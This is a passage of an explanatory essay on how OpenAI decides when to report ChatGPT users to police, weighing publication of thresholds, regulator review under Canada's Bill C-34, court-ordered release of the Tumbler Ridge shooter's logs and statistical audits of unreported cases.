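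Monitoring can also discourage people from talking. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may describe them to a chatbot because he can't face telling a person. If he thinks that any mention of violence brings the police, he may say nothing, and then neither the model nor a reviewer can direct him to help. This is an argument for publishing the general criterion, because he could talk with less fear if he knew that OpenAI contacts the police only about an imminent and credible risk to others. Therapists in the United States face a similar problem and usually tell new patients when they would have to break confidentiality.

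Greater precision might help him further, but it would also help someone actually planning an attack decide what not to say. The company would then lose its warning, though the danger would be no smaller. Ghani's officer at least behaves better while he waits for the count to fall, but a user who only stops writing about his plans is not behaving any better.

No one knows how many people are in each group. OpenAI could learn something about the frightened users by asking a random sample of people whether they had avoided discussing a problem and what they believed would happen if they discussed it.

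### Who could see the exact thresholds

A company that withholds its exact thresholds from the public can still show them to outsiders who are able to judge them. In April 2026 Solomon said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The review was still going on in September, when the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were extracts from the shooter's chats. Solomon's office said he had not known about those conversations. It added that OpenAI's improvements mattered but that it would be "premature to say they are sufficient", as Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* reported. Access to the protocols had evidently not given the minister a view of the case that prompted the review, and reading the rules alone can't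 show an outsider how well staff apply them.

Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament in late September, would create a Digital Safety Commission and require AI companies to reduce the risk of chatbots encouraging violence. Companies would have to disclose their safety measures, and evidence that the measures work, to the regulator and the public. Bruno thinks the regulator also needs the power and expertise to inspect that evidence. With such a regulator, a company could publish its general rule and its results but show the exact thresholds only to the regulator. Similarly, American agencies publish their rules but may withhold guidelines that would help people evade the law.

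Courts can force a company to reveal more than a regulator would ask for, but only about cases that have already gone wrong. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reported that OpenAI had failed to keep those conversations from the public. Once the logs are public, anyone will be able to compare them with OpenAI's statements that they fell short of its old criteria and would meet its new ones, which will reveal something about where both thresholds lie. Disclosure through the courts also depends on somebody continuing to sue. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reported that in November British Columbia's departing attorney general was calling on the incoming government to confirm that it would continue the province's case.

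Independent auditors could check cases that the company decided not to report, to look for mistakes before anyone is hurt. Suppose they draw 300 at random from those that reached the final stage of review, and find none that they would have sent to the police. If the company were wrongly holding back 1% of such cases, a sample with no mistakes would turn up only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The auditors could publish this result without disclosing any criteria, but to get it they would have to read the private conversations of 300 people whom the company had decided not to report.
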